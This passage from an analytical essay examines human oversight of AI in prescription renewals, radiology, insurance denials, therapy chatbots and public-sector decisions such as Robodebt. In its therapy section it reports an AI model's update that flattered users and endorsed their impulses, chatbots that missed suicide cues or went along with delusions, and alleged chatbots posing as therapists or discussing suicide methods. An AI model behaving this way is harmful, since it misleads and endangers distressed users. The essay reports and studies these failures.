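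Utah went furthest, though it had thinner evidence. In January 2026 the state announced a twelve-month pilot in which software from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot is limited to 191 common drugs, according to HLTH's *Utah Tests AI For Routine Medication Refills Through Regulatory Relief Program* (2026). The software cannot renew high-risk drugs and passes uncertain cases to a clinician, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). A doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10% of later ones, the law firm Dinsmore explains in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Politico reported when the pilot began that Doctronic had taken out malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

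At the start, the main public evidence was the company's statement, reported by Deseret News (2026), that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. A regulator can't learn from that figure how serious the other 1% of cases were, or whether the system or the doctor was right. The 250 checks are a better safeguard, but they are likely to miss rare errors. If a doctor finds no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. A fault that affects one renewal in a thousand has about a 78% chance of never appearing in the 250. Sampling 10% of renewals afterwards will eventually find such a fault, but by then some patients will have taken the drug.

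In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter setting out their concerns about the pilot. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Pilot* (2026). In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the software should have to consult the patient's existing health record. It compared the pilot with ordinary renewals, which is a fair standard, since a busy doctor may also renew a prescription without reading much. But the pilot was by then in its fifth month, and it would have been better to settle what information the software needs before the first prescription.

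In all three examples, the regulator gave the machine a narrow task and a way to hand difficult patients to a person. The doctors now see the cases where they are most likely to help, instead of approving every result. This depends on the machine identifying the difficult cases, which a developer can test in advance.

### Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

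Those ten years have passed, and radiologists are in short supply. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*. *The New York Times* reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton spoke, to more than 400. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists found that demand for CT and MRI scans grew by 11% in 2023, while the number of radiologists grew by about 6%.

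Mousa gives several reasons. Most programs answer one narrow question, such as whether a scan shows a stroke, and many do worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training images. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images, and the rest on work such as talking to patients and colleagues, supervising scans and teaching. When digital images made reading faster in the 2000s, doctors ordered more scans. Regulators and insurers have also been slow to accept reports that no doctor has signed. Hinton told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

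AI has meanwhile made radiologists more productive without removing them. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, software scored the mammograms of about half of the 105,934 women, and usually one radiologist read each of these mammograms instead of two. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, and the software reduced their reading by 44%. No more cancers than usual appeared between screening rounds, which suggests that the single reader was not missing cancers that two would have caught. This is stronger evidence for people and machines working together than any of the diagnostic trials provide. The trial shows that the software can replace the second radiologist, but it did not test the software alone, so it cannot show what the first radiologist adds.

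Hinton's mistake is a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts when a profession will end, but it is weaker evidence that doctors make the machines safer. A hospital may employ more radiologists because it has more scans, because their other duties take time, or because the law requires a signature. Only the programs' failures at unfamiliar hospitals support the claim that machines cannot fill the doctor's role, and engineers can work on those failures. The other reasons could keep radiologists employed for decades even if their review of any particular image added nothing.

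### Reviewing a claim in 1.2 seconds

A doctor's legally required signature can also become the entire review. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on the PxDx system at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. The system checked whether the test or treatment on a claim matched a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If it did not, the system sent the claim to a Cigna doctor to deny. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way. They took an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could sign off fifty denials in ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

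Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, that it helped doctors get paid faster for routine procedures, and that nobody was denied care because patients had already been treated. The last point is true, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay may receive the bill. If the software only matches codes, doctors had even more reason to review the claims, since a list of codes cannot allow for an unusual patient. Cigna's doctors had the training and authority to make such allowances, but the company's procedure gave them no time to do so and no reason to open the file.

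SB 1120 would at least make this harder in California. It covers reviews both before and after treatment, and it requires the professional who decides to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. It also rightly requires a doctor's decision on denials, where a mistake is most likely to hurt the patient. But it sets no minimum time for a review and does not require insurers to measure how many wrong denials their doctors catch.

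## Therapy: the claim that only people can care

The usual reason for keeping machines out of therapy is that they cannot care about anyone, and people have argued about this since the first chatbot. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program that searched a typed sentence for key words, split the sentence around them and reassembled the pieces as a reply. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here", the program swapped the pronouns and replied "Your boyfriend made you come here". Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, chose a therapist because therapists can plausibly act as if they know almost nothing about the world.

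Users confided in ELIZA anyway. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was only a program, but after a few moments with it she asked him to leave the room, according to Get Therapy Birmingham's *The Algorithmic Dream and Human Reality*. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. Colby, Watt and Gilbert estimated in *A computer method of psychotherapy* (1966) that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour, which would help hospitals that were short of therapists. They expected therapists to help design and run the system, not to be replaced by it. At 300 patients an hour, a single therapist supervising all of them would have had 12 seconds for each.

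Weizenbaum answered in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which mixes claims about what computers can do with claims about what they should be used for. He held that human thought does not reduce to logical functions, as *The Limits of Computation* explains, and that a machine without a human body and upbringing could not understand a person's troubles as another person does. He also wrote that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", because nobody knew how to make computers wise. This objection also depends on capability, despite its ethical wording, because the word "now" implies that it would lapse if somebody built a wise computer.

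Weizenbaum rejected Colby's proposal on purely moral grounds. He allowed that computer therapy might be feasible and might even help some patients, but called it immoral because it put a machine in a role that requires respect, understanding and love. Because the objection is moral, no experiment can refute it. It is most persuasive when a patient could have either a person or a machine. Colby was writing about patients who might otherwise get no treatment, and anyone who would refuse them the machine has to say what those patients should do instead.

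### Four things called empathy

People use the word "empathy" for at least four abilities or attitudes. Recognition is working out what someone feels. Responsiveness is answering in a way that makes the person feel understood. Shared feeling is feeling some of what the person feels. Commitment is caring what happens to the person, and acting on that care even when doing so is unwelcome or inconvenient.

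Safety in therapy depends mostly on whether the therapist recognises danger and is committed to acting on it. A therapist who misses a hint about suicide cannot respond to it, and one who notices but wants to keep the client happy may not ask about it. One can judge commitment by behaviour, such as whether a therapist will contradict a client or refer them to a doctor. The law already judges therapists this way. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, regardless of what the therapist feels.

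Responsiveness probably affects whether therapy works. Robert Elliott and colleagues (2018) combined 82 samples with more than 6,000 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between a therapist's empathy, as rated by clients or observers, and the result of treatment. That accounts for about 8% of the variation in results. Part of the correlation may arise because clients who are getting better think more highly of their therapists.

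Responsiveness without commitment can be dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because the update flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up ratings. People in distress may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that makes things worse.

Shared feeling seems least necessary, since a therapist who is as frightened as the client is not much help. The best argument for it is that it often produces commitment in people. A machine would have to get its commitment through training and testing, and a company that earns more when people chat for longer has a reason to train it to prolong conversations instead.

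### Comparing the replies

Most of the evidence concerns responsiveness, and machines do well on it. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on Reddit and put them to ChatGPT. Health professionals who did not know which reply was which preferred the chatbot's in 79% of evaluations. They rated 45% of its replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. But the doctors were volunteers whose replies ran to about 50 words, while ChatGPT's ran to about 200, so the results partly reflect how much time the doctors had to write.

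Later researchers compared AI with more skilled people. Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht (2025) ran four experiments in which 556 people read replies to descriptions of personal experiences. They rated AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, including those of trained crisis-line workers. Gabe Hatch and colleagues (2025) showed 830 people replies by therapists and ChatGPT to eighteen couples-therapy scenarios. The readers could rarely tell them apart, and generally rated ChatGPT's higher on principles of good therapy. Alastair Howcroft and colleagues (2025) reviewed fifteen studies that compared chatbots with health professionals, and thirteen favoured the chatbots. The pooled advantage was equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale.

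Nearly all of this evidence comes from text, often judged by someone other than the person in distress, so it leaves out the face, voice and silences of a therapist in the room. The experiments also used short exchanges, so they could not test whether the writer would notice a client getting worse over six weeks. They do refute the claim that machines cannot produce words that people find caring, which was a large part of the case against machines in therapy.

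People value a reply less when they are told that a machine wrote it. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, and that the AI was better at detecting their emotions, but people felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine experiments in which more than 6,000 people received AI-written replies. Those who were told that a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about the person, rather than understanding.

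Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that readers still preferred the AI's replies when they knew an AI had written them. The results are compatible, because labeling a reply as AI-written can lower its rating and still leave it rated above a worse reply.

The label effect may be reasonable even though the words are identical. A message from a person is also evidence that somebody spent time on you and might do so again. People who discount the machine's message are reacting to the lack of shared feeling and commitment. This is a good reason to tell people what they are talking to and to keep human therapists available, but a weaker reason to stop someone from knowingly choosing a machine.

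### Whether patients get better

Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) at Dartmouth College ran the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, called Therabot. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 used Therabot while the other 104 waited for access. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Four weeks later, the total falls had reached 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and worries about eating also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for about six hours on average. They all knew it was software, but they rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

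Therabot was compared with a waiting list, so the result shows that it was better than waiting, which is what many people would otherwise do, but not that it matches a therapist. Liana Spytska (2025) compared therapists with another chatbot, Friend, in a study of 104 Ukrainian women with anxiety disorders. On two standard scales, anxiety fell by 45% and 50% in the women who saw a therapist three times a week, and by 30% and 35% in those who used Friend. The therapists did better, but few health services could provide that many hours of therapy.

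Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations and had to step in 28 times, 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with human monitoring, and a company that cites it to support an unmonitored app is leaving out the staff's contribution to safety. The trial's 106 Therabot users were also far too few to reliably reveal a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

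General chatbots are harder to study because people use them for so many purposes. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people by the end. The researchers did not control how long people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Still, the fact that people keep coming back to a chatbot isn't enough to show that it is helping them.

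Chatbots have done worse on tests of recognition than on tests of responsiveness. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots messages that would alarm a therapist. In one, a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges, and some chatbots answered as if the question were about sightseeing. Others went along with delusions. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a developer can train a newer one on such messages, so a safety case would need new results on messages the developer had not seen.

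### Deaths and lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotional and sexualised relationship, and that one had posed as a licensed therapist. The company pointed to new safety features and argued that the chatbots' output was protected speech, but a judge let most of the case go ahead. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle this and several similar cases.

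The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he started using it, and that he had violated its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards.

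The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm. If so, the software detected the risk, but no person or program was responsible for acting on the flags. A counsellor who recorded that many warning signs and continued the conversations without acting on them would probably lose their licence.

Many more cases have followed. By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued the company on a single day in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence, over chatbots that presented themselves as psychiatrists (Ruttenberg, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot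 for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, 2026).

The lawsuits cannot show whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so if 100 million ordinary Americans used a chatbot that had no effect on their risk, about 14,000 of them would still die by suicide each year, some after talking to it in their last days. The same numbers are a reason for alarm, since a chatbot that raised the risk by just 1% would cause about 140 more deaths a year, and nobody could see them in the national statistics. A court can still judge whether a careful company would have prevented a particular reply.

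OpenAI has mostly responded by changing the product. It added parental controls, and in October 2025 it said that its newest model gave acceptable replies in 91% of a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The conversations were chosen to be difficult, so the 9% failure rate doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, but it is still high for replies to people who may be in danger.

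### Laws that reserve therapy for people

Illinois was the first state to ban AI therapists outright, in August 2025. *Public Act 104-0054* prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, and for drafting treatment plans if they review and approve them. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

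The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy", so legislators reserved responsiveness for people. They also reserved recognition by banning AI from detecting emotions, which is harder to defend. An AI-written treatment plan is legal once a therapist has approved it, but the ban on detecting emotions has no such exception. On its face, it would stop a therapist from using software to search session transcripts for signs of suicidal thinking that the therapist had missed, even though most people would consider that a safety measure.

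IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a news release from the state's licensing department, gives three reasons for the law: to protect patients from unqualified products, to protect children, and to protect "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". The state's branch of the National Association of Social Workers helped draft the law, according to Southern Illinois Now. Crootof and colleagues use the term "warm body" for a human whose role exists to protect a job, a purpose rarely stated so openly. The first two reasons might still be good ones, but the third would apply no matter how much the machines improved.

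Other states have written different rules. The table draws on Moen (2026), *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots*, a guide from the maker of a mental-health app.

| State | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental-health chatbots are legal but must disclose that they are AI; companies may not sell users' health information |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or offer AI "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care |
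| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Nearly the same as Illinois |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Companies may not advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional |

In *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, Ruder (2026) counts seven bans by November 2026, adding Vermont, Colorado and Maine and leaving out Utah.

California nearly joined them. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, quotes the head of the state's psychological association as saying that a chatbot cannot provide the "clinical judgment, accountability, and human connection" of psychotherapy. The World Medical Association says almost the same thing, word for word, about doctors. The release adds that chatbots cannot detect tone or eye contact, which is true of a program that only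 reads text, but engineers can give a program a microphone and a camera. The bill, SB 903, would also have banned AI from detecting emotions, which would have little point if machines could not detect them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he thought its restrictions were too broad, including a rule that a professional must directly approve the results of routine screening. He signed a different bill, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently doing work reserved for licensed clinicians and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment.

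A ban based on what machines cannot do needs a way to find out when they can. A bill before the Illinois General Assembly would exempt supervised research at academic medical centres, require a report on the results by July 2029 and expire in 2030. The expiry date is a good idea. But researchers could use AI only to supplement licensed professionals, so they could not test a chatbot on its own, which is the test that would show whether the reason for the law still holds.

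### Where people go instead

These laws mainly cover products sold as therapy. Nevada's ban on AI "specifically programmed" for mental health care seems not to cover a general assistant that also helps with homework. The Illinois Act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and it is unclear how the Act applies to a chatbot whose user starts talking about a divorce.

Many people ask chatbots for emotional support. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. The figure was 22% among those aged 18 to 21. More than nine in ten of those who had asked found the advice helpful. Padilla's office cites a *Harvard Business Review* report that ranks therapy and companionship among the most popular uses of ChatGPT. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025) sampled ChatGPT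 conversations and found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, but people were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, so that share is nearly 50 million. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

People have practical reasons to turn to chatbots for therapy. A chatbot is available at any hour and costs little or nothing, and nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to Padilla's office. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) also attributes part of the demand to an overburdened system, and raises concerns about people relying on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight.

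Step 4 of the argument, that the person will stay in the role, therefore fails even though therapists are still there and seven states protect their position by law. Many of the people the law was meant to protect are talking to chatbots instead. A ban can make this worse. If it removes a specialised product monitored by trained staff, such as Therabot, but leaves general chatbots available, users lose the safer kind of chatbot and do not gain a therapist.

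Legislators have also started to regulate the general products. Moen counts twelve laws in eleven states that require "companion" chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, adds independent child-safety audits and lets an injured child or their parents sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These laws require recognition and a small part of commitment. An auditor can test for both by sending messages from invented users in trouble, though a referral only works if the user calls the number and somebody answers.

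## Courts and public offices: a person who must answer for the decision

Judges, police officers and benefits officials often use software that scores people, for example by estimating how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. These officials can jail someone or stop their income, and the person affected cannot choose a different authority. Many laws therefore require a human decision-maker, for two reasons that legislators seldom separate. The first, a claim about capability, is that an official will notice when a score is wrong or does not fit the case. The second, a normative claim, is that anyone with power over citizens should have to answer to them for using it.

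### What the law requires

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company or authority may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

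A company might get around the word "solely" by having someone sign whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors behind it secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. A German court found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The CJEU concluded that if a lender relies that heavily on a score, producing the score is itself the automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

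The judgment rightly looks at what happens in practice, but how often people agree with a machine is a poor measure of how well they check it. If software is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time. A reviewer who reversed a random fifth of the software's yes-or-no decisions would look more independent but would raise the error rate to 23%.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about what the person must be able to do. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. If a system identifies someone from a face or another physical feature, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Recital 61, a non-binding explanation of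 the rules for courts, allows AI to support judges but adds that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity".

Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed it in a simplification law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, policing and courts. High-risk AI built into regulated products follows on 2 August 2028.

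Article 22 may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the proposal would also have let companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the rewrite would turn a prohibition into a permission, and the EU's data protection authorities also wanted to keep the prohibition. An April draft described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition but accepted the wider contract exception. Member states settled their negotiating position in October, but Parliament had not yet settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The original Article 22 still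 applies.

Britain has already replaced its version of this rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make most such decisions if they tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A minister can also define meaningful involvement by regulation, which could make the standard strict or too weak to matter.

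The British reform moves human involvement from before the decision to after it, where it helps only people who complain. Suppose one in ten people with a wrong decision asks for a review, and the reviewer corrects half of those decisions. The system then corrects only 5% of its wrong decisions, and even a perfect reviewer would raise that to only 10%.

### Forty-one policies and what they ask of people

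*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world and found three approaches to human oversight.

| Approach | Documents | What the person is supposed to do | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Take some part in the decision, or review it on request | A token signature may be enough, and people have to complain after the harm |
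| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Override the algorithm when it is wrong or does not fit the case | People tend to override it in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Have authority to disagree, understand the algorithm, and weigh all the relevant information | Nobody defines "meaningful", and the three requirements do little good or are very hard to meet |

Green cites evidence that people make both kinds of mistake. London police who checked alerts from a live facial recognition system thought matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, typically to detain people despite a recommendation to release them, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The usual remedies have also worked poorly. In several experiments, explanations made people trust an algorithm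 more even when it was wrong, and automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

### Testing the overseers

Much of this research used members of the public. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Yiling Chen asked more than 500 online workers to estimate the chance that real defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Workers who saw a risk score made better estimates than those who did not, but worse ones than the score alone. Seeing the score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. The workers had no training and nobody's liberty depended on their estimates, so the experiment is weak evidence about judges.

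In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI that was either discriminatory or programmed to be fair. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Participants with the fair AI made choices that were less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

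A reviewer who changes right outputs as often as wrong ones has a catch rate *c* equal to the false override rate *f*. The threshold from the section on chess and forecasting, *f*/(*c* + *f*), is then one half, so review improves the results only if the machine is wrong more often than right. Gaudeul and colleagues compared whole systems instead of counting errors in single recommendations, so they did not measure *c* and *f* directly. But a bank would have very little reason to expect such reviewers to catch discrimination.

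Field studies of real officials have found more mixed results. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, which gave judges risk scores to help them keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges did respond to the scores, but neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell overall. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as high-risk because young people reoffend more. This leniency was a mistake if a judge's job is only to predict crime, but many people would say the judges were right if the job is also to punish people according to how much they are to blame, which the score did not measure.

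In nearly 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose whether a judge would see a risk assessment before deciding on cash bail. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, reports that the assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following it alone would have made them worse. This result favors the human decision-maker, though the assessment was only a simple formula based on a few facts about the defendant. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated a more powerful algorithm on New York City's records and estimated that it could cut jailing by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Nobody tried it on actual defendants, and the records cannot show what jailed defendants would have done if released.

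Some of the best evidence for human review comes from child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Their software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score for a family because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the score in those cases, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They knew things the score did not reflect, such as what the caller had told them. Like Meehl's observer who has heard about the broken leg, they had separate evidence to check the machine's answer against. By contrast, the bank and hiring staff in the European experiment mostly had the same file as the AI.

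All these studies involve a score or recommendation that researchers can later compare with an outcome. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human oversight is harder when police use language models, which write summaries and assessments in ordinary prose. A summary can leave out an important fact even if every sentence in it is true, and there is no agreed standard for marking it right or wrong. Relins and Birks want police to pause operational use of these models until there is better evidence. A police force could still test part of this oversight by removing a known fact from a sample of summaries and counting how often officers notice.

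### Cover for a bad system

Green's second charge is that human oversight makes people accept systems they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, partly because they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory. There is no reason to show judges a score that may not change a sentence, and if the score may change it, the judges' discretion does not address the court's worries about errors and bias.

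The person who must answer for a decision can also draw blame away from those who chose the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man in 2020 after software wrongly matched his face to a shoplifter's. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did do a poor job, since a tool that unreliable can at most suggest whom to investigate, but the chief chose to give it to them. The city settled the man's lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone. That rule protects people better than telling officers to use their judgment, because it requires evidence that did not come from the software.

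Green proposes replacing this reliance on individuals with what he calls institutional oversight, in two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions must write a report showing that the use is acceptable at all, that the decision does not depend too much on individual discretion, and that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection. If the agency wants a person to oversee the algorithm, it must test whether people can do so, first with laypeople and then with the officials themselves, and keep monitoring them. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use until the council has discussed it in public and approved it.

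This puts the burden of proof where a safety case would. The weakness is that Green keeps human decision-making as the default in most situations without requiring it to pass the same test. Officials who decide alone can also be biased and inconsistent, so a council that turns down a mediocre algorithm may be keeping a human process that is worse.

### Robodebt

In its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government took human decision-makers out of the process. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023.

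Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records mostly showed a total for the year. When that total did not match what someone had reported, a compliance officer used to investigate and could ask the employer for payslips. From 2015 the Department of Human Services removed most of this work and told people to explain the difference themselves, often years later. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

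A hypothetical worker earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the second half. The software averages the income over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 each. It therefore flags A$13,000 as undeclared income during the time on benefits and issues a demand for repayment. The arithmetic is correct, but the method gives a false result for almost anyone with irregular work, including many people who claim benefits.

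Without the officers, the department could increase its reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The commission also heard from the mothers of young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

The missing capacity was not mysterious or uniquely human. An officer needed to know that an average doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and a program could have followed the rule that no debt arises without fortnightly figures. The officers had sometimes averaged incomes too, but they usually looked for better evidence first. The department removed them without giving that task to anyone or anything else.

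People elsewhere in the system noticed the problem. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would not be lawful. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials that the debts were wrong. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts based on averaging. The department did not appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished, and it kept sending the letters. All of these people had judgment, and the tribunal members could also correct decisions, but only for one person at a time. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in court.

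The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, who had proposed the scheme as a minister and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. He denies this. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. The two most senior had already left, so it could not demote or fine them. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025. The government refunded about A$750 million, paid A$112 million in a first settlement, and agreed to pay a further A$475 million in September 2025.

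Green's procedure would have had a fair chance of stopping Robodebt, because it would have required the department to publish a legal justification that government lawyers had already rejected. Holmes similarly recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and that a public body have the power to audit them.

### Judges who could themselves be judged

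Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), look for a defence of human judges that would still hold if machines got better. They accept that people currently catch some errors that machines miss, but expect this argument to "wear thin" as the technology improves. They argue instead from democratic equality. Because citizens govern themselves, they reason, nobody should hold power over others without being subject to it too. A person who decides another's fate should therefore be someone who could, in principle, face such a decision, a requirement they call role-reversibility.

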